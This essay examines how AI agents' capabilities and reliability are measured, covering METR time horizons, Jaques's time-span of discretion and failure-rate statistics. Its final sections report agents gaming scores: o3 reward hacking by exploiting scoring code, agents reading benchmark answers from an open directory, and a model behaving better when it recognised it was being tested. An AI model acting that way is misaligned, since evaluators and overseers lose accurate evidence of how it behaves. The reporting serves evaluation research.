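Choosing what to research is a common example of work with slow feedback. A researcher may need years to find out whether a new direction was worth pursuing, and even then may not know whether a failed project was a bad idea or a good one badly carried out. METR has tried to measure parts of this judgement. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on an open-ended research task in June, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

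METR added more such tasks in its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. By contrast, METR found that progress on tasks with checkable answers was still exponential.

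Press accounts of the evaluation-design results make two claims that are hard to reconcile. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that none was good enough for METR to use. Both also report that Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". If the bar was usefulness, a model slightly above it would probably have produced at least one useful design.

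Both statements could be true if METR set the bar below the standard for an evaluation it would run, but neither account defines the bar. Both accounts draw on *MIT Technology Review*'s coverage, so their agreement that no design was useful is not independent confirmation. The improvement over the year is more informative than that finding. If successive models' designs scored 20, 40, 60 and 80 points and METR needed 85, it would be right to call all four useless, but the fifth model might well succeed.

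The staff's scores are themselves a surrogate. An evaluation is useful if researchers learn something from running it, and a design that seems clever may turn out to have a loophole that every agent exploits. Staff can anticipate only some of these problems. Many philosophical arguments will never have a later result to check the ratings against. If the standard is agreement with human experts, a model that notices a flaw the experts missed will be marked down for it.

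There are also few judgement tasks, so any trend in them is uncertain. Putz, who worked on METR's update, told *MIT Technology Review* that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

### Whether skill at checkable work carries over

Some people think models will acquire research judgement as a by-product of getting better at work with quick feedback. Much of what looks like judgement consists of smaller skills that a program can test, such as estimating how long an experiment will take or noticing that a result is too good to be true. Human researchers also get slow feedback on their biggest choices, and a scientist may see only a handful of research programmes through in a career. Good scientific judgement must therefore come partly from other sources, such as small experiments, colleagues' criticism and reading about others' successes and failures. Models can learn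 from at least some of these too.

The improvement in evaluation design is the most direct evidence for this view, because METR's staff have no automatic answer key for a model to train against. This evidence isn't conclusive, because developers may have trained their models on human or AI ratings of similar work.

Evidence from inside Anthropic is more dramatic but less direct. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities had been advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (as summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself and observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. If research judgement could improve only through slow feedback, one might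 have expected a shortage of judgement to hold the company back by now.

But Anthropic's researchers could still be making the important choices while AI carries them out faster. The measure of progress also comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and most benchmarks test work that is easy to check. A faster rise in the index could therefore partly reflect more training on checkable work. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

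Other tests suggest that the transfer is incomplete so far. METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its performance in a contest to train a small language model quickly. But it thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers "No", based on early results from a test called InnovationEval. Neither conclusion rules out gradual transfer, since a model can have much better judgement than its predecessor and still be far from able to replace a research staff.

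A more direct test would be to ask models and experienced researchers to choose between pairs of proposed projects, some with results due in a week, some in six months and some in three years. If models matched the researchers on the one-week projects but fell behind as the delay grew, they would seem to be learning something narrower than research judgement from quick feedback. The developer would have to wait three years for the last results, but it could save every new model's choices in the meantime and score them all then.

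## Task length as a measure of responsibility

Jobs in which mistakes take years to show are usually senior ones. In the 1950s the psychoanalyst Elliott Jaques used this observation to grade jobs. His *time-span of discretion* is the longest period for which someone in a job uses their own judgement before a manager could tell whether it was good enough. METR's time horizon also describes work by a length of time, and for the best AI models it has reached about a working week. It measures something different from Jaques's time-span, so it does not indicate how senior a job AI could do.

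### Jaques's time-span of discretion

Jaques was a consultant to Glacier Metals, a British metal-parts maker with repeated pay disputes. Like many companies, it used *job evaluation*, in which an analyst gives each job points for skill, effort, responsibility and working conditions, then converts the total into a rate of pay. *Measurement of Responsibility* (Laner, Grossman and Baker, 1969) explains that job evaluation works well on the shop floor but fails above the level of foreman, where nobody has defined standard performance.

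Jaques replaced the points with a single factor, the length of time a person's judgement goes unchecked. Every job has a prescribed part, where a manager can easily check whether someone followed the rules, and a discretionary part, which calls for judgement. Jaques measured time because nobody can measure the amount of judgement directly. The period ends when slightly poor judgement would have built up enough for the manager to notice. Progress meetings and annual appraisals don't count as checks.

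In one of Jaques's examples, an analyst asks a manager how many invoices a clerk should check in a day. The manager can't say, because some take seconds and others take an hour. The analyst then tries extreme numbers. One a day is too slow and a thousand is impossible, and they settle on 30 to 35. A clerk who checks 28 or 29 a day is slightly too slow, but would be only 10 to 20 invoices behind after two working weeks. If the manager would first notice the problem then, the clerk's time-span is two weeks.

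Managers usually have several tasks in progress at once, so Jaques graded their jobs by the longest task. He first measured a task's length up to the point when poor judgement would become apparent. He later measured it up to the target completion date, which is easier to find out. Measured this way, one plant manager had tasks of two, three and five years, which involved planning, new equipment and extensions to the plant.

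Jaques claimed that time-span rises with rank, and that irregular time-spans are associated with conflict and dissatisfaction. He also claimed that people with the same time-span give similar figures for fair pay, even if they do very different work. Laner and colleagues accept that the evidence gives the method some support. However, the link with rank is weak evidence that time-span measures responsibility, because many other things, such as office size, also rise with rank.

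The evidence on fair pay was also uneven. Wage earners with the same time-span disagree a good deal about what they should earn, and the disagreement shrinks only in managerial and technical jobs. Wage earners probably think physical effort and qualifications should count too. At Glacier, they refused to let Jaques's method replace job evaluation, even for a trial.

Different analysts also got different time-spans for the same jobs, partly because the result depends on the longest task, which an interview can easily miss. In a study of plant managers, Laner and colleagues found no task longer than a year and a half in the daily running of a plant. If the interview with the plant manager's boss had covered only that work, it would have produced that figure instead of five years, an error of 70%. Observing everything a vice-president does could take five to seven years, so the analyst has to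 rely on what the vice-president's boss remembers.

Long tasks are not always important. A manager might spend five years reorganising the archives and six months negotiating a merger. Laner and colleagues describe an alternative measure that adds up the staff time, equipment and other resources that someone can commit before a superior checks how well they used them. By this measure, the merger would count for far more than the archives.

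The method can produce plausible results in ordinary organisations. Gould, in *Measuring Levels of Work in Academic Libraries*, applied it to 37 posts in four libraries and found time-spans from two weeks to eighteen months. But the method grades the job rather than the person doing it, so a reckless chief executive and a careful one with the same assignments have the same time-span.

### How METR measures a time horizon

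METR grades the performer. It starts from tasks of known length and finds how long they can get before an agent fails half the time:

1. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If two engineers take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the ordinary average is 2.5.
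2. An agent attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and METR's staff review any that look like cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task in human working time, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. This is a *logistic* curve, in which the logarithm of the odds falls linearly with the logarithm of task length.

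Some of the task lengths are estimates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR could not get valid human times for 29% of the 228 tasks in the set it used until late 2026, so it used expert estimates instead.

An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could tell these groups apart in advance would get much more use from the agent than the 50% figure suggests.

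### Time until review and hours of labour

The two measures can differ widely, as they do for Jaques's clerk, whose time-span is two weeks but who takes about 15 minutes on average to check an invoice. METR would count the clerk's work as a 15-minute task done many times, because a company could divide the invoices among many people. METR gives the same reason for not counting a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task.

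The two measures differ even more for the plant manager. Suppose the manager spends 200 hours over five years on a plant extension, while builders, suppliers and officials do the rest of the work. The time-span is five years, but if METR could turn the manager's share into a single task, its length would be 200 hours, or about five working weeks.

Neither number measures how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a 40-hour horizon might finish a task that takes a person 40 hours before the end of the day. It could also run for a month and achieve nothing. A company could give its agent a three-month time-span by deciding not to check its work for three months, but this would not make the agent better at the work.

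A time horizon is defined at a particular success rate, which a time-span lacks. But the usual rate of 50% is far below what an employer would accept in most delegated work, let alone in a chief executive's.

### From 50% to 99%

For an agent with a horizon of 40 hours and a β of 1, the curve gives an 80% chance of success on a 10-hour task, because 1 ÷ (1 + 10/40) is 0.8. For a 99% chance, t/h has to be 1/99, so an agent that can do a week's work half the time reaches 99% only on tasks that take a person about 24 minutes or less.

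The 99% figure depends heavily on β, even if the 50% horizon stays the same:

| β | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 hours | 2.5 hours | 15 seconds |
| 1 | 40 hours | 10 hours | 24 minutes |
| 2 | 40 hours | 20 hours | 4 hours |

METR does not report a 99% horizon, partly because it has too few tasks. Suppose it had 30 tasks of a given length. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time would pass them all about 74% of the time, and one that succeeds 97% of the time would pass them all about 40% of the time. The test would often not distinguish the two agents, even though the second fails three times as often. In a note for METR, Kwa estimates that a 99% horizon would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths.

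Those tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were broken, a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both horizons come from the same curve, which has only two adjustable numbers, so they are not independent measurements. Kwa points out that an agent's 80% horizon can even fall when the agent improves on very hard tasks, because the improvement flattens the whole curve. Moss (2026) argues in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten.

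A different type of curve can also fit well. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared METR's curve with one in which the chance of success falls by the same proportion for every extra hour of human work. On a collection of mathematical programming problems, the two curves ranked the models similarly and gave roughly similar horizons. But their predictions differ greatly for very long tasks. With a 40-hour horizon and a β of 1, METR's curve gives a 9% chance of success on a 400-hour task, while the other gives about 0.1%. Finding out whether an agent could manage a ten-week project therefore requires testing it on projects of about that length.

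### Longer tasks and faster doubling

METR has had to keep adding longer tasks as agents improve. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By the end of 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from under 2 hours to over 20 hours because few tasks were long enough to show where the model began to fail.

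METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger task set, TH1.1, with 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, up from 14. This narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5 to between about 3 and 12 hours. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the others.

The new tasks also changed the trend. Among models released since 2023, horizons doubled every 165 days on the old set and every 131 days on the new one. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. The models had not changed, so the apparent speed of progress depends partly on which tasks METR includes.

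By the spring of 2026, the best agents succeeded at nearly every task in the set, and small choices in the analysis had begun to matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in fitting the curve. Correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected older models' less. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

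Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update uses a newer set, TH2, with much longer tasks. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold when they doubled every seven months.

This is much faster than the long-run trend, but it does not show that progress sped up again in 2026. On TH1.1, horizons had already doubled every 4.3 months among models released since 2023, and every 2.9 months among those released since 2024. The new figure falls between these two, and the change in tasks could explain differences of that size.

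Newsroom America describes the lengths of the added tasks as estimates. That is understandable, because timing four engineers on a month-long task would take four months of skilled work, and some of the engineers might fail. But an expert's guess of a month could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and such errors matter more as the share of guessed task lengths grows.

### Whether longer means harder

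METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a person makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with the results of 26 AI models on TH1.1. They used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every student from the students' right and wrong answers. They then plotted each task's estimated difficulty against the time it takes a person.

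Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the time humans needed over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small improvement there can produce a large rise in the time horizon. Suppose one model solves 50% of 3-minute tasks and 44% of 30-minute tasks, and its successor solves 56% and 50%. The horizon rises tenfold, from 3 minutes to 30, although the success rate at each length rises by only six percentage points. Another tenfold rise, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, takes a much larger improvement.

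The correction matters mainly for models from around the time of GPT-4, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models in the data, METR's curve and the new ones nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

They also found that METR's published horizons almost exactly match their own estimates of the models' abilities, once they rescale those estimates to fit the chart. The match is closer than with their corrected horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how much AI has improved at this set of software tasks, even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

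Difficulty could flatten again for longer tasks, or rise steeply. Nguyen and Fithian studied tasks of up to about 30 hours, and their results don't guarantee that difficulty keeps rising at the same rate beyond that. If two-month tasks mostly consist of the same steps as one-week tasks, an agent that masters one-week tasks may soon manage two-month ones. If two-month tasks require the agent to notice in the fifth week that the original plan was wrong, the next doubling of task length could be much harder than the last. METR could look for such changes by making the same plot for TH2.

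In some kinds of work, the time a task takes a human is a poor predictor of its difficulty for AI, whether the task is short or long. METR found only a weak relationship between the two on questions about videos. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, did not predict whether a model would succeed. Management may be similar, since a chief executive might need three weeks to prepare a routine budget but only ten minutes to make the harder decision of whether to trust a new business partner.

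### Errors in the human times

When METR fits its curve, it treats each task's length as exact, even if the length comes from a few engineers or an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, treating the lengths as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less stable.

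Engineers differ greatly in speed. An error as large as the typical difference between them, made in the same direction on every task, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the measured horizon were 10 hours, the true horizon could then be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

Failed human attempts are another source of error. An engineer who gives up on a task after six hours would probably have needed longer to finish it. METR leaves such attempts out, which makes tasks look shorter than they are. Including them raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Kwa defends leaving them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

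An error that grew or shrank with task length could still change the doubling time. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to better engineers, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test. Those tasks would then look too short, and AI would be progressing faster than the chart suggests. If Witkin is right that specialists save the most time on long tasks, AI would be progressing more slowly than the chart suggests. METR could help resolve this by publishing more about who attempted which task.

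Even a well-established past doubling time does not determine how task length will grow in the future. Moss fitted four reasonable trends to the TH1.1 data. All four matched the data about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely.

### Work without colleagues or context

METR acknowledges that people and agents start its tasks with little background, so it compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Executives depend far more on what they already know about their company, such as which supplier always delivers late and which director will oppose a plan. An agent might learn some of this by reading every email the company has kept, but METR's tasks don't test whether it can.

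The tasks are also cleaner than most work, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. Someone running a company often has to decide what the task is. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's original study, and they still lag on the judgement tasks that METR scores separately.

Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. When METR applied its method to other fields, horizons were similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at its screen, partly because the models' vision was poor. If that gap still held, a model with a 40-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 24 minutes to an hour for this kind of computer use. The gap has probably changed since METR measured it in 2025, but it shows that quoting one horizon for a model without naming the kind of work can be misleading.

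Kwa adds that a company can't hand over every task shorter than an agent's horizon. Some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially if its mistakes are hard to spot. A longer horizon also doesn't necessarily save a proportionate amount of labour. If a new agent needs help five times in a project instead of ten, but its mistakes are subtler and each takes two hours to fix instead of one, its supervisor still spends ten hours on repairs.

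Projects that last months usually involve other people, but the tasks METR used for long software and research work are all self-contained, with no repeated exchanges with a person. Kwa therefore says there is no right answer to what a three-year horizon would mean. It could describe an agent that replaces an employee and gets the same feedback from a manager, or one that needs no manager. Jaques would have given those two jobs very different time-spans.

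## Best performance, ordinary performance and rare failures

A company that lets an agent work without a manager needs to know how well the agent usually performs and how often it makes a serious mistake. Many tests instead measure its best performance. Personnel psychologists have long had the same problem when measuring people, and the classic evidence comes from supermarket cashiers.

### Fast tests and ordinary shifts

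*Maximum performance* is what someone can do when trying hard under observation, and *typical performance* is what they do day to day. In 1988 Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli asked cashiers to ring up standard trolleys of groceries as quickly and accurately as they could, and compared their speeds with those the tills recorded on ordinary shifts. The two speeds correlated at only 0.14 among new cashiers and 0.32 among experienced ones. If speeds follow a bell curve, the faster of two experienced cashiers on the test would also be faster on an ordinary shift only about 60% of the time.

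People reach their maximum performance when they know that someone is assessing them, agree to try hard, and have to keep it up only briefly. Nearly everyone makes an effort in those conditions, so the results mainly reflect differences in ability. Over an ordinary month, differences in motivation matter more. Klehe and Anderson, in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, tested this explanation by giving 138 people an internet-search task. Under maximum-performance conditions, the participants tried harder, and their results were explained less by differences in effort and more by differences in skill.

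A board that interviews candidates for chief executive mostly sees their maximum performance. Answering strategy questions well for an afternoon is weak evidence that a candidate will still read the risk reports carefully in the fourth year. It is probably better evidence of how the candidate would handle a crisis, when people are watching closely and the effort has to last only a few weeks.

### The best of several attempts

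An AI agent's best results can be much better than its ordinary ones, even though it doesn't get bored with its job. Its results vary by chance from one attempt to the next and depend on how much the testers help it. *CEO-Bench* ranks models by their best run of three, so it reports something close to maximum performance.

If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

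chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of success in all k attempts = p^k

An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 0.2% chance of succeeding in all five. Researchers call the first figure pass@5 and the second pass^5.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap on 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking, updating an insurance claim or giving an employee access to a program. A run passed only if the company's records ended up correct and the agent had changed nothing else. The researchers ran each task 20 times. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, succeeded in 52% of runs. It solved 89% of the tasks at least once, but only 11% all 20 times.

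The 89% is useful to someone who can easily check every result and discard the failures, as a programmer can with code that has good tests. But a company can't make 20 attempts at a customer's refund and keep the best one.

Testers can also raise a score before the first attempt by trying different instructions, adding better tools, giving the model more time to reason or training it on similar tasks. AI evaluators use the term *elicitation* for drawing out abilities a model already has. Training goes beyond elicitation, and it can raise scores substantially. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B in their own simulator, its success rate per run rose from 52% to 61%.

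The right amount of preparation depends on the purpose of the test. Evaluators who want to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon should try very hard to draw out its abilities, because a determined criminal would do the same. A company choosing an agent for its accounts department needs to know how the agent scores with the instructions and tools the company will give it. If a developer publishes a score without describing the preparation, neither the evaluators nor the company can tell whether the score suits their purpose.

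### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes its approach from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. It divides reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures, which are meant to be separate from accuracy.

*Consistency* is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. If it succeeds on a share p of its attempts, its score for that task is:

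outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds scores 1, one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Other measures of consistency compare the steps an agent took and the time and money it used.

*Robustness* is how well an agent copes with changed conditions. The researchers measure it by dividing the agent's success rate under the changed conditions by its normal success rate, and they cap the result at 1. If rephrasing the instructions lowers an agent's success rate from 80% to 60%, its robustness to rephrasing is 0.75.

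*Predictability* is how well an agent's confidence predicts its success. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always gives its confidence as 80% is perfectly *calibrated*, but its confidence doesn't show which fifth of its work needs checking. *Discrimination* measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, as the chance that the agent was more confident about a task it completed than about one it failed.

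*Safety* combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm it does:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a serious one 1, so one serious violation in 100 tasks gives the same safety score, 0.99, as four minor ones. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall average because good scores for everything else could hide a rare disaster.

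The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The 165 GAIA questions require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors. The agents attempted each task five times. The researchers also rephrased the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. They asked the agents to rate their confidence after each task and used an AI judge to check whether the agents had broken any rules.

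Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Recent models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, but still sometimes charged or refunded the wrong amount. Most models performed well when tools failed, but many did worse when someone rephrased the instructions. Consistency improved little. Discrimination, which measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the most accurate agent, which succeeds on 80% of tasks, scores only 0.54 for discrimination, where 0.5 is no better than chance. A manager who used that agent's confidence to decide which work to check would do little better than picking at random.

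The poor result for consistency is harder to interpret, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent in the tracker succeeds on 17% of tasks and scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, not far below the most accurate agent's 0.85. Consistency can also fall when an agent improves. Suppose an agent always succeeds on 40% of tasks and always fails on the rest, which gives it a consistency score of 1. Its successor always succeeds on the same 40% and succeeds four times out of five on the others. Almost any employer would prefer the successor, which is 88% accurate, even though its consistency score is only 0.62.

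Agents could therefore become much more useful even if this measure improves slowly. An early version of the study also used a formula that gave every task with mixed results a score of zero, which made agents look more erratic than they were.

### A workday without a mistake

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tested whether agents could get through a whole day's work. In each of 56 simulated companies, the agent has a nine-hour workday, nine business systems, a handbook and 15 colleagues. It has routine duties and a project it can't finish without colleagues' help, and new events keep changing its priorities. A day counts as solved only if the agent completes every required duty and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. The top two models differ by eight days out of 56, which could be due to chance.

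This rule suits work in which one missed step can spoil the rest. An agent can also score low under it while doing individual duties to a high standard. If each day had 20 independent duties (an invented number), an agent that solved 70% of days would get about 98% of its duties right. But the rule counts a forgotten report and a forbidden payment as the same failure, so a board couldn't tell from the score whether the failures on the other 30% of days were minor or disastrous. The colleagues also follow scripts written in advance, according to *CoworkerBench* (2026), which removes some of the unpredictability of a real office.

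The gap between partial and complete work can be much larger. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) gave agents 101 programming assignments in a simulated organisation where 26 colleagues each knew only part of what the software should do. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Agents often failed to follow up when a colleague put off answering a question. But even when two of the models received the full requirements at the start, they completed no more assignments, although they passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests. Of the requirements that agents reported as finished, 31% failed their tests.

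Requiring repeated success lowers scores even on very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 of them, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score under this stricter rule, 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

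Independent errors could explain a fall of this size, because four independent answers, each with a 96% to 98% chance of being right, would all be right 85% to 92% of the time. The researchers built the families from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the 86% doesn't describe easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so an agent that mostly reads contracts might do better.

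### How small failure rates add up

An executive's decisions depend on one another, so a failure rate that seems small for one decision can be serious over a year. If an agent makes 50 independent decisions, each with a 98% chance of success, the chance that they all succeed is:

0.98^50 = 0.36

The agent would have only a 36% chance of getting through the year without a failure. To raise that chance to 90%, it would need a success rate of about 99.8% per decision.

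Showing that an agent is this dependable takes a lot of trials. Suppose it has completed n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of f that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05, so f ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure to show that a failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. If the agent fails once, showing a rate below 1% takes about 470 trials. METR doesn't report a 99% time horizon partly because it has too few trials.

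No chief executive makes 300 large acquisitions. For one who has made six without a disaster, the upper bound on the disaster rate is 39% (from the exact formula, since 3/n is too rough for so few trials). The record rules out an executive who usually fails, but it can't distinguish a very careful one from one who takes a one-in-five chance of disaster each time, because 26% of executives who took that chance would still get through six acquisitions without a disaster.

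### Whether failures are independent

Both calculations assume that each trial or decision is independent of the others. Li and colleagues' 20 runs of each task are a good check on this assumption:

| Model | Success per run | All 20 runs, if independent | All 20 runs, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 0.03% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 0.001% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 0.0002% | 10.9% |

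Failures cluster in particular tasks, and sometimes in whole fields. Claude Opus 5 never failed on nearly half of the tasks, which would be almost impossible if it had the same 66.5% chance of success on every run of every task. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 69% of runs on retail tasks but only 8% on car insurance.

Clustering of failures helps a company that repeatedly gives an agent the same kind of work. Suppose an agent always succeeds at 98% of the kinds of decision it might face and always fails at the other 2%. If the company picks one kind at random and gives the agent fifty decisions of that kind, there is a 98% chance that all fifty will succeed. The company can also soon learn which kinds to keep for people. But if the fifty decisions are all of different kinds, the chance that all will succeed is only about 36%. Executives' decisions are unusually varied, so clustering helps a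 board less than it helps the head of a call centre.

Clustering also makes a clean record less convincing. An agent that passes 15 tasks 20 times each has 300 clean runs. If success depends entirely on the task, these amount to only 15 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate across tasks is 18%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent runs would give.

The 36% figure also doesn't account for agents repairing their own mistakes, which they often do. Gupta and Chandwani found that agents recovered from 70.3% of observed errors when automatic checks gave them structured feedback. If an agent repairs 70% of its mistakes, a failure rate of 2% per decision falls to about 0.6%, and the chance of getting through 50 decisions without an unrepaired mistake rises from 36% to 74%.

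But recovery depends on finding out about the mistake and responding to it. Li and colleagues analysed failed runs and found that, in an average of 80% per model, the main problem was that the agent didn't recover from a tool error, a failed lookup or an unmet condition. Sometimes it carried on as though the action had worked. An error message is therefore not always enough for an agent to recover. The 80% doesn't contradict the 70.3%, because it leaves out errors that agents repaired in successful runs.

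Executives often get no signal when they make a mistake. A bad acquisition may look fine for two years while the company makes other decisions that depend on it. This dependence doesn't change the chance of a year without mistakes, but it makes years with a mistake worse, because one mistake leads to others.

### Managing to the target

Even a large number of independent trials can mislead if people or agents behave differently because of the measurement. *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (Kerr, 1975) collects examples from many kinds of organisation. One insurer wanted its staff to pay claims accurately and measured accuracy by counting complaints and returned cheques. Customers complain when underpaid but rarely when overpaid, so the staff learned to pay doubtful claims, which could make them appear more accurate while they were becoming less so.

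Executives can treat profits in a similar way. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) asked 401 financial executives what their companies might do if they were about to miss an earnings target. About 80% said they would cut spending, such as on research, advertising and maintenance. About 55% would delay a new project, even at a small sacrifice in value. Only about 8% would change their accounting assumptions. Adjusting the business or its accounts to produce a desired profit figure is called *earnings management*.

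The survey is strong evidence that executives consider such choices normal, but weaker evidence of how much they cost. Executives may also be more willing to admit to cutting a budget than to manipulating the accounts. An outsider would struggle to check, because a company may have a good reason to spend less on advertising.

In AI, *reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend. For example, an agent that has to make a program pass its tests might edit the tests. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in about 30% of its runs on one set of research tasks, but in under 1% on a larger set of mostly software tasks. In the research tasks, the model could see the code that calculated its score. The difference suggests that opportunity matters a great deal, as it does with managers, and that a rate of reward hacking from one test may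 not apply to another.

The researchers at Princeton found several such opportunities in their own harness. It stored the answers to GAIA in a directory that the agents could open. In many cases, agents also looked up the answers on a website with a copy of the benchmark. The researchers closed these loopholes before publishing their final results.

They also removed the benchmark's name from the file paths the agents used, because the name revealed that the agents were being tested. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a particular problem in tests of conduct, because the model may follow rules that it would break at work, much as a cashier may speed up when observed.

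Developers report evidence of this in *system cards*, the documents they publish with new models. In Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model voiced a suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the actual rate of recognition may have been higher. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal activity associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more in some tests. This suggests that its good behaviour partly depended on recognising the test, although suppressing internal activity can also disrupt a model in other ways.

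More trials don't solve this problem. Suppose a model breaks an important rule in 0.1% of the situations it classifies as tests and in 3% of real ones. It would complete 300 tests without a violation about 74% of the time, and the 3/n rule would put its failure rate below 1%.

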